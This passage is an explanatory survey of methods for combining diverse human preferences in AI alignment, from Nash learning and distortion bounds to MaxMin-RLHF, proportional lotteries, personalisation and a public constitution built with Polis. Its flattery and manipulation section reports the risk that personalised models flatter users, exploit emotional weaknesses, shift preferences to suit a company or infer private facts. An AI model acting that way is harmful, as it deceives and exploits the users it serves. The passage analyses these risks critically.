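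In the 60/40 example, the blunt joke beats each of the other responses by 20 votes. Any lottery that sometimes draws the gentle joke or the refusal loses to the blunt joke on average, so the maximal lottery always selects the blunt joke. The mean utility is 0.6, and the minority gets 0. The maximal lottery selects a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists, so randomization doesn't help a minority facing a united majority.

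Munos and colleagues argue that their solution suits diverse populations partly because it changes smoothly as the mix of people changes. They describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. Standard training always produces one response if the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, and always produces another if that type is slightly more common. In both cases, the Nash solution gives each response about a third of the time. But this smoothness depends on the cycle. With two responses and no penalty, if support for one response falls from 51% to 49%, the Nash solution goes from always giving it to never giving it.

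### Nash learning in practice

Munos and colleagues also adapt the closeness penalty from standard training, subtracting it from each player's payoff. Let τ be its weight, which β denoted earlier. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on such games, identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. If the reference model tells the two jokes equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained model tells the blunt joke 73% of the time. It still tells the gentle joke because of the penalty, not because of the 40 raters' answers.

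During training, the language model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how many people would prefer the language model's response. In the Nash-MD version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model. This saves memory because the developer doesn't have to store earlier versions of the model as opponents.

Munos and colleagues tested several blends on a summarisation task, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best blend to a model with standard training in about 60% of comparisons. A model trained only against the fixed reference model won 15%. The team cautioned that the two approaches used different learned models of preference, and that they meant the test to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior. The test also measured overall win rates, so it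 does not show how the method treats people who disagree with the majority.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement directly, using simulated people with opinions about colours. Three of five people ranked blue first, red second and green third, while the other two ranked red first, green second and blue last. These rankings match the 60/40 example, with blue as the blunt joke, red as the gentle joke and green as the refusal. They drew 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population and trained copies of Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour.

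| Population | Standard training | Maximal-lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours, 60/40 split | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Same people, green removed | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three colours, majority cycle | One arbitrary colour every time | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The results match the theory closely, as expected when the model only has to produce one of three words. They are good evidence that training can reach a maximal lottery in a simple case, but weak evidence that it can do so with long answers and real raters.

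Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the switch from blue to red as a failure of standard training, because green is irrelevant to the choice between blue and red. But in the 60/40 example, taking account of the refusal protected the minority. Ignoring the refusal makes the outcome more stable but lowers mean utility.

Maximal lotteries have a clearer advantage when some responses are nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often reword one answer many times, and the number of rewordings can change what standard training favours. Suppose the candidates include four versions of the blunt joke, and raters are evenly divided between any two of them. Each version then has a Borda count of 0.54, against 0.52 for the gentle joke, so the blunt joke wins only because the model rephrased it. Such copies don't affect a maximal lottery, because they share the probability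 that the original would have had.

### Losses that imitate Copeland and Kemeny voting

A developer who wants to follow majorities without running a game can change the formula used to fit the reward model. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) proposed two such formulas in *Differential Voting*. One imitates the Copeland rule, which counts wins, and the other the Kemeny rule, which minimises disagreements. For each comparison, the losses are

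Soft Copeland: −v · tanh(k · (σ(Δ/s) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) · Δ²

Soft Kemeny: σ(−v · Δ/s)

Here Δ is the first response's lead in score, and v is 1 if the rater chose that response and −1 otherwise. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, s sets how gradual the curve is, k sets how quickly the Copeland loss levels off, and λ sets how strongly large leads are penalised. The Kemeny loss is near 0 when the scores agree with the rater and near 1 when they don't, so its sum is roughly the number of disagreements. Both losses level off, so once a pair is clearly in the right order, widening the gap barely lowers them.

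An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss failed to find the Copeland winner when preferences formed a cycle or were nearly tied. Soft Copeland found it when there was a stable majority, but was unreliable near ties. Soft Kemeny produced rankings much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. In further tests with several hidden groups of raters, it always selected the Condorcet winner when one existed.

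These tests gave each option its own score and involved no language model, so they do not show how the losses behave in a large reward model or during policy training. The label "Copeland" also needs qualifying, because when k is very large and the penalty is negligible, the Copeland loss is −1 for each comparison the scores get right and +1 for each one they get wrong. Minimising the total therefore minimises disagreements, which is the Kemeny rule. The paper proves that the Copeland loss orders a single pair correctly, and that a score computed from the fitted rewards counts how many other options each option beats under those rewards. Neither result shows that training ranks several options by how many majority votes they win.

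A table of properties in the paper also lists Kemeny as always choosing the Condorcet winner but not always choosing an option that most people rank first. Without restrictions on the possible rankings, these entries can't both be right, because an option that most people rank first beats every other option head-to-head and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

Either rule would put the blunt joke first in the 60/40 example. The Kemeny ranking is the same as the majority's ranking, with 80 disagreements across the three pairs. Any ranking that puts the gentle joke first would have at least 100.

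### How wavering reveals intensity

So far, the 100 raters have answered with perfect consistency. Real people often waver between options they value almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied raters who waver in this way. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y over z with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(z)))

In this formula, β measures how closely choices follow utilities, so a larger β means less noise. This β is unrelated to the closeness penalty. In this model, unlike in standard reward training, each person has their own utilities.

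The table applies this formula to the choice between the blunt joke and the gentle one. Each member of the majority values the blunt joke 0.2 more than the gentle one, and each member of the minority values the gentle joke 1 more.

| β | How often each of the 60 picks the blunt joke | How often each of the 40 picks it | Share of all comparisons it wins | Nash learning tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
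| 5 | 73% | 0.7% | 44% | Gentle joke |
| 8 | 83% | 0.03% | 49.9% | Gentle joke |
| 20 | 98% | Almost never | 59% | Blunt joke |

At β = 5, members of the majority care so little about the difference between the two jokes that they pick the gentle one about a quarter of the time, while the minority almost always picks it. The gentle joke therefore wins 56% of comparisons with the other joke. It also wins 97% of comparisons with the refusal, so Nash learning selects it. Just above β = 8, the majority chooses consistently enough to outvote the minority, and the result switches to the other joke.

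Noise in people's choices can thus partly solve Dahl's problem of measuring the intensity of preferences, if people waver more when they care less, as Shirali and colleagues also assumed.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues compare training methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the utility that was possible. If raters always choose the option they prefer, any rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists has infinite distortion, because a very slight preference held by 51% of people can override something very valuable to the other 49%.

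Noisy choices reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the S-shaped curve flattens out. At β = 5, a preference of 0.2 moves a rater's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split. A preference five times as strong moves them 49 points, only about twice as far. At β = 20, the two preferences move choices by 48 and 50 points, so they look almost the same.

Suppose, for example, that β is 5 and 20% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority's strong preference almost exactly balances the majority's weak one, and with a slight adjustment to the group sizes, comparisons split evenly for every pair of responses. The comparisons then can't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its mean utility is 0.2 and theirs is only 0.08. With a long list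 of responses, a developer would almost certainly miss it and lose a factor of about 2.5 in mean utility.

This argument covers every possible method when each rater makes one comparison. More comparisons per rater could help, because the same people keep choosing the special response. Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit still applies to any method, including standard training and Nash learning, that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, a 2026 paper, studies asking people to judge the same pair repeatedly. For any fixed number of repeats, it constructs two populations whose answers look statistically identical but whose average utilities rank the responses in opposite orders.

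### Bounds for the two training methods

With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For large β, this is about half of β. Nash learning achieves exactly this value, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee. The proof needs only two facts. First, the Nash policy by definition wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Second, the S-shaped curve lies between straight lines, so a response can't win half of its comparisons if its average utility is too far below its opponent's. Under these bounds, the largest possible gap is a factor of D.

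Gölz and colleagues proved that standard training without a closeness constraint has a distortion of at most D² and, for large β, at least about β.

| β | Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

To suggest a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues consider people who would choose the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning.

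Requiring the trained model to stay close to a reference model does not change the limit for Nash learning, but standard training can do far worse. In the paper's example, most people like response c best, place a small positive value on a, and place none on b. A tiny minority values only b. Almost all comparisons in the dataset involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Nearly everyone prefers c to both, so the few people who value b can raise its score above a's.

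This error would be harmless if c were available, but the reference model almost never produces c, and the constraint stops training from making it common. That leaves a and b, and the trained model produces b. At β = 5, a minority of just over 2% is enough for this to happen, and a is worth about nine times as much as b on average. At β = 10, the ratio can exceed 600. Gölz and colleagues proved that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if the developer can pair responses unevenly for comparison.

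Such cases depend on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the reference model writes. Developers often generate the compared responses with a model close to the reference model, and the paper leaves open how bad standard training can be when the two sets of responses match. The paper is also purely theoretical and does not measure the distortion of any trained language model. It considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes each person.

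Nash learning has a stronger worst-case guarantee than standard training, but it can still do worse in a particular case. In the 60/40 example, standard training with all three responses sampled equally selects the gentle joke at both β = 5 and β = 20, for a mean utility of 0.88. Nash learning also achieves 0.88 at β = 5, but only 0.6 at β = 20.

### A good average can leave a minority with nothing

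Gölz and colleagues say high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and they leave fairness to future work. In the earlier variant of the 60/40 example, where the 60 value the gentle joke at only 0.2, the blunt joke has the highest mean utility. A model that always told the blunt joke would have a perfect ratio of 1 for this population, even though its response would be worth 0 to each of the other 40 people.

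Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) addressed this gap in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They measure distortion within each group, allowing groups to overlap, and train one policy that can respond differently to different groups. For every group, their method aims to ensure that no lottery is much more popular with its members than what the policy gives them. With enough data, each group then gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

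A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. The gain is plausible, but the test involved choosing among four drinks rather than conversations with a chatbot. The method also requires information about which groups a user belongs to. If that information doesn't predict what people want, the guarantee can be no better than before.

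### Whether an assistant should choose at random

Language models already choose their words partly at random, so a lottery over responses would be easy to deploy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that when majorities form a cycle, a policy that always gives the same response cannot represent the lack of agreement. Standard training would settle the three-rater cycle by some accident of the training run and apply the result to every user. If the model instead draws afresh for each response, no group loses every time.

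A lottery is reasonable for low-stakes matters of taste, such as the tone of a joke, where people ask often and a bad draw does little harm. It is harder to defend when a response is seriously bad for someone. In the three-rater cycle, each person gets their last choice a third of the time, so over ten conversations the chance of getting it at least once is about 98%. The lottery's odds depend only on how many people prefer each response to the others, not on how bad a last choice is for the person who gets it. If one response were tolerable even to whoever ranked it last, and the others were intolerable to whoever ranked them last, it would be better to give the tolerable one every time.

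Choosing answers at random also treats similar people differently. Two users who ask whether a medicine is safe should not get different advice because of a random draw, and a user who asks twice and gets opposite answers has good reason to distrust both. On questions of fact, the developer should find out which answer is correct. On contested moral questions, a response that explains the disagreement might beat each one-sided answer, but only if the developer includes it among the candidates.

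An operator can also easily undo the lottery after training by setting the model to favour its most probable output. A 50/40/10 lottery would then produce the same response nearly every time.

An assistant that knows what a user prefers can often avoid the lottery by giving that user a suitable response. When it has to treat everyone alike, a maximal lottery does not help the 40 raters, because it randomises only if no response beats all the others. Giving them a share of the responses proportional to their numbers requires a different training rule.

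## Training rules that protect minority groups

Some training rules help a minority like the 40 raters by favouring whichever group the model serves worst, giving each group's favourite response a share of the output, or training a separate model for each group or person. Proportional shares and separate models resemble devices that constitutions use to protect minorities. A developer who uses any of these rules has to find out which preferences each group or person holds.

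### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to maximise the average reward of the group whose average is lowest. The idea comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that a society should be judged by how well its worst-off members do.

They first proved that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences. Pooling the comparisons averages the groups' preferences, weighted by size. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the distance between its own reward parameters and the pooled ones is at least

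ε(1 − s) / (4D)

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors. With two groups, the bound for a 40% minority is one and a half times the bound for a 60% majority. A second theorem extends this result to the trained policy, showing that it necessarily serves the group less well than a policy trained for that group alone.

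What Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result applies to MaxMin-RLHF as well as to ordinary training. No single policy can fully satisfy two groups with opposed preferences. MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy, so it only changes how much each group gives up.

The method works in five steps:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
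3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments settle.
5. Train the policy in small updates. Before each update, find the group with the lowest average reward, then change the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the usual closeness penalty.

Suppose a rater made three choices. One reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and another assigns them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The products are about 0.10 and 0.34, so the rater joins the second model's group. The procedure is related to Dawid and Skene's method, but it sorts raters by what they prefer instead of how often they seem to be wrong.

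If the developer knew the utilities in the 60/40 example and had to pick one response, max-min would choose the gentle joke, as would the cautious scoring rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested. A policy that mixes the two jokes can do slightly better by the max-min standard. Telling the blunt joke one time in six gives both groups an expected utility of 0.83. The mean over all raters falls from 0.88 to 0.83, because the 40 lose more in total than the 60 gain.

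### Tests of MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their simulated data, 80% of raters preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews without regard to length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences did not conflict.

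In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated users from pairs of groups with different preferences. A single reward model did badly for a group that supplied little of the data. With equal numbers of users, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many users, it predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. The procedure for finding groups did much better, and after four rounds it had placed every simulated user in the correct group.

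The team then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original's, first by group A's preferences and then by group B's.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten A users per B user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
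| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of users, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. In that column, its advantage for group B is two to eight points. Some of that could be chance, because the test used only 50 prompts. The groups were also artificial, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find groups among real people, whose preferences overlap and change.

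### Who counts as worst off

Max-min faces Shirali and colleagues' objection that shifting all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off without changing anyone's choices. If the developer added one point to all of the 40's scores, the blunt joke would score 1 for both groups, and max-min would select it every time. A developer can set the scales by convention, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, but the choice of convention can determine the result.

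Max-min also ignores group size. Suppose one more rater joins the 100 and gets utility only from a refusal, not from either joke. If the developer treats this person as a third group, the best max-min policy refuses 47% of the time, and everyone's utility falls to 0.47. A small group also supplies less data, so its reward model is likely to have larger errors. Those errors matter most when the group appears to be the worst off, because training then optimizes for its scores.

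One remedy is to combine the worst-off group's interests with the average. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts direct preference optimization and acknowledges that focusing on the worst group can hurt average performance. It therefore proposes minimising

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (highest loss of any group)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices. Training minimizes the average loss when χ is 0 and the loss of the worst-predicted group when χ is 1. Values in between limit how much a tiny group can influence training.

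However, a group may have a high loss because its members answer inconsistently, not because the model serves them badly. How well the method protects a minority also depends on which responses are compared. With χ at 1 and all three responses from the 60/40 example, the method fits the data as if the two groups were the same size, which favours the gentle joke. If only the two jokes are compared, the highest loss is smallest when the model keeps its original odds of telling each one, so the reference model determines which joke is more likely.

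Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, offer a smoother compromise. They estimate a score rᵢ for each person i and combine the scores for a response as

(1/α) · log(average of e^(α·rᵢ) over all people)

As α approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. Large negative values bring the result close to the lowest score, and large positive values bring it close to the highest. In the variant of the example where the 60 value the gentle joke at only 0.2, the blunt joke has the higher average, but the gentle joke scores higher under the formula once α falls below about −1.5.

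Because the formula averages over people, one person has less influence than under strict max-min. With α at −5, the gentle joke would stay well ahead even after the rater who wants only refusals joined. But the formula still requires scores comparable between people, and someone has to choose α.

Rules that focus on the lowest score can also reward dishonesty. Park and colleagues describe raters who divide 100% between two answers according to how much they like each one. All but one of them give 20% to the first answer and 80% to the second, while the last rater gives 60% and 40%. The strictest rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales these to 33% and 67%. If the last rater instead claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the result becomes 60% to 40%, which is that rater's real opinion. The last rater can do this however many other raters there are.

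Park and colleagues address this by charging raters for the harm their answers do to others. If opinions are combined in a suitable way, each rater then does best by answering honestly, whatever the others report. They suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or a company could adjust raters' pay. But people with unusual views might often pay the most, which could drive away some of the people the rule is meant to protect.

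### Giving each group a share of the responses

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a rule that makes each response roughly as common as the people who like it best. It treats everyone with the same first choice as a group, and asks a training rule to meet four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the policy less likely to give it.
- **Pareto efficiency:** the policy respects unanimous preferences.
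- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each group's favourite is at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that lies cannot raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size. The limit is below 100% unless the group includes everyone.

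Standard training and Nash learning both fail the last two conditions. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, meets all four conditions, but the developer has to know people's first choices.

Pairwise comparisons alone may not reveal which groups the raters fall into. If half the raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, even though a was the first choice of half the raters in the first case and is nobody's first choice in the second.

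Comparisons do, however, limit how large each group can be. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the group cannot be larger than the share of raters who prefer the response to its strongest rival. The rule calculates this upper limit, u(y), for each response and then sets

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of the upper limits for all responses)

In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 for the blunt joke, 0.4 for the gentle joke and 0 for the refusal. They add up to 1, so the model tells the blunt joke 60% of the time and the gentle one 40%, matching the split in first choices. When there are three responses and people split evenly between every pair, each limit is 0.5 and the limits add up to 1.5. Each response then appears a third of the time, and every group is guaranteed at least two-thirds of its proportional share.

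The guarantee can be much weaker when there are more responses. With M responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every possible population. For 20 responses, that is a tenth of its share. A developer can add up the limits for a particular dataset to see whether its guarantee is better than this.

The limits also restrict what a group can gain by lying. In the 60/40 example, neither group can make its favourite more common by lying, whereas under Borda count fewer than half of the 60 could change the winner. But a group can still gain by lying if its members care about more than their first choice. If the 40 valued the refusal at 0.5 instead of 0.4 and pretended to like it best, the model would tell the blunt joke only 43% of the time, and the group's average utility would rise from 0.40 to 0.43.

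### The price of proportionality

No rule can both guarantee each group a share and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a parameter that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. The table shows the results without this adjustment. The win rate measures how often people would prefer the policy's output to a baseline's. The baseline was a random choice for films and the original language model for the other tests. The last column gives the proportion of its fair share that the worst-represented group received.

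| Test | Training rule | Win rate | Lowest proportion of fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| | Standard | 78% | 0 |
| | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0 |
| Expertise of answers | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style of answers | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |
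| | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 0.38 |

The film test, which used rankings by 1,297 real people, shows the trade-off clearly. For the other three tests, the researchers simulated the preferences and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The new rule made almost no difference in the expertise test, which the researchers attribute to noise from using GPT-4.1 to decide which group each answer suited. They describe the results as initial evidence.

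Even exact proportionality can leave a minority poorly served. As with preference matching, the 40 would hear the blunt joke most of the time, although the 60 like the gentle one nearly as much. The rule overlooks the gentle joke as a compromise because it considers only first choices, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Like other lotteries, it also serves nobody consistently, even when the overall proportions are right.

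### Differences within groups

Methods that give each group one reward model still assume that everyone within a group wants the same things. This can hide the people who most need protection. Suppose ten of the 40 get nothing from either joke and want only a refusal. The average utility among the 40 is then 0.75 for the gentle joke and 0.55 for the refusal. With two groups, max-min still selects the gentle joke, which gives those ten people nothing.

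A third group would reveal them, but a developer doesn't know in advance how many groups to look for. In Park and colleagues' analysis, using too few groups means each reward model combines the preferences of people who disagree, while adding groups leaves each model with less data and larger random errors. Sorting raters by demographic traits doesn't solve the problem, since people with the same traits often disagree, as in the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected.

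In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of weighted reward models that reflects raters' disagreements without sorting people into groups. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. The developer needs several raters for each pair but doesn't need to know who they were.

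In the 60/40 example, a reward model that ranks the responses a, b, c with a weight of 0.6 and another that ranks them b, c, a with a weight of 0.4 match every vote. No other combination of rankings does. Everyone prefers b to c, so the only possible rankings are a, b, c; b, a, c; and b, c, a. Nobody can rank them b, a, c, because a would then beat c by a wider margin than it beats b, and both margins are 60 to 40. But usually many different sets of reward models fit the votes equally well, so an individual reward model may not represent any real group.

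Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of raters. Halving the permitted average squared error roughly doubles the number that is sufficient. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, so they build an approximate one:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who chose each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
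2. Measure the gap between the set's votes and the raters' votes on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to fill the gaps, then adjust all the weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until accuracy on separate data stops improving.

The tests used Llama-3-8B and four datasets, three of which contained real people's judgements. In many cases, a set of two to four reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could if it counted as one vote for the response it scored higher. The gains tapered off after about six models. This comparison favours the set, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split for a pair of responses. However, it cannot represent the two opposed rankings behind that split.

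A calibrated set may include a reward model that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues showed that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of accuracy. But this could also remove a reward model that represents a small minority. If 10% of raters disagree with everyone else on a fifth of all pairs, a reward model for that minority disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a model for the majority. A strict enough cut-off would treat the minority's model as an outlier, although the minority's views may be reasonable.

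The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model in the set. It can then pick a policy at random for each request, or avoid randomness by showing users several answers side by side, combining the answers into one, or choosing the policy that fits a user's stated preferences. On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing public disagreement.

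Halpern and colleagues' method can be hard to use with existing data. They report that several high-profile systems learned only from labels that recorded one winner per pair, not how the raters split. Halpern, Park, Chakraborty and their colleagues all tested their methods on models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on the much larger models that companies deploy.

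### A model for each person

Separate models would give everybody their favourite joke. The table compares this with the other rules, assuming that the developer knows everyone's utilities.

| Rule | What the model tells | Utility for the 60 | Utility for the 40 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min with one response | Gentle joke | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Max-min with a mixture | Gentle joke five times in six, otherwise the blunt one | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
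| Proportional shares | Blunt joke 60%, gentle joke 40% | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Separate models | Each side's favourite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Few people will make enough comparisons to train their own reward model from scratch. Park and colleagues therefore score responses with a weighted sum of features, like the reward models that Ge and colleagues studied, but everyone shares the same features and each person has their own short list of weights. Suppose a language model produces 4,096 features for each response, and ten combinations of them capture what people care about. For 1,000 people, the developer has to estimate about 51,000 numbers, instead of the 4.1 million needed to give each person a weight for every feature, and only ten more for each new user.

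Park and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons from the five real raters who had contributed most. Each rater supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. When the team retrained part of the language model, Llama 3 8B, to find better features, both personal reward models and a version with two groups predicted choices significantly better than a single reward model. Without this retraining, personal weights on the original features were less accurate.

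The test is good evidence that real raters differ in ways a model can learn. But chatbot users will rarely make thousands of comparisons, and opinions about summaries are less contentious than opinions about religion or politics.

Gârbacea argues that developers should make personalisation the default. She cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks, over models without personalisation. Cost is a common objection, since a company may have hundreds of millions of users. She replies that a developer can keep one large model and add a small set of weights for each user, and that existing software can run thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor. A system can also store a user's preferences as text and include them with each request, which requires no training.

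### Flattery and manipulation

A model that learns what users like may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Gârbacea warns that personalised systems could confirm people's beliefs, exploit their emotional weaknesses, and gradually shift their preferences in directions that suit the company. The systems could also infer private facts, such as political views or health conditions, from apparently harmless preferences. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of policies partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

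Gârbacea replies that people may prefer not to live in a filter bubble, and that a model can learn this preference too. She wants developers to let users inspect, correct and delete what a model has learned about them, and to require some diversity in the views it presents. These measures would help users who notice a problem, but effective flattery is hard to notice.

She also argues that aggregated models manipulate people by making everyone more alike. She cites Abdulhai and colleagues' 2026 paper, which found nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after heavy use of language models. This is a reason to worry about uniform models, but it does not show that aggregating preferences caused the change. A shared bland style is also less dangerous than a system that can predict which arguments will persuade a particular person.

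### When other people bear the effects

Like Mill's harm principle, personal models work best when a choice affects only the user, and they cannot settle which joke to tell a mixed audience. Nor should a user's taste for insults decide what the model writes about somebody else. Gârbacea accepts this limit and proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts a model's behaviour into three categories:

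| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, format, length, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people |

This also answers critics who fear that personalisation would leave auditors and regulators with no common standard to enforce. But some cases are hard to classify. The blunt joke involves both tone and religion, and the two groups may disagree about whether sharing it harms anyone.

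Gârbacea wants people to set the limits through open deliberation and to have a way to challenge them, much as legal systems make common rules for citizens with different values. Even if each side had its own model, the majority of 60 and the minority of 40 would still have to agree on those limits.

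## Choosing the principles of a public constitution

The 60 and the 40 could vote on general principles instead of agreeing on their common rules one joke at a time. A developer could then use the winning principles for constitutional training in place of principles written by its own staff. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this with members of the American public in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting language model as, to their knowledge, the first trained on principles collected from the public.

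### From 1,127 proposals to 75 principles

The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, choosing them to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large consultations. Polis shows people one short statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The team arrived at a constitution in six steps:

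1. The researchers wrote 21 opening statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", to show participants what a useful proposal looked like.
2. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one, or on all of them if there were fewer.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
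4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions.
5. The researchers ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The researchers stopped at 95 ideas to make the public constitution comparable to Anthropic's own, which contained 95 at the time. Those ideas became 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both lists and estimates that about half of the concepts overlap. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. They also more often describe what a model should do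 than what it should avoid.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis starts with a table of votes that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most and uses them to place each person on a flat map, where people who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into a chosen number of groups. It gives each group a centre, assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

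Most of the table is empty. Dividing the total number of votes by the number of participants gives about 38 votes each, so a typical participant voted on roughly one in seven of the 275 statements. (Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, but they seem to have divided by the number of statements submitted.) The software therefore has to compare people who may have voted on few of the same statements.

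The number of groups also depends on the software. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis consultations and found that the standard version considers only two to five groups, so it cannot choose a single group even if participants broadly agree. It also updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually upwards. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but changing the number of groups can change which principles enter a constitution.

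### The consensus formula

The group-aware consensus (GAC) of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

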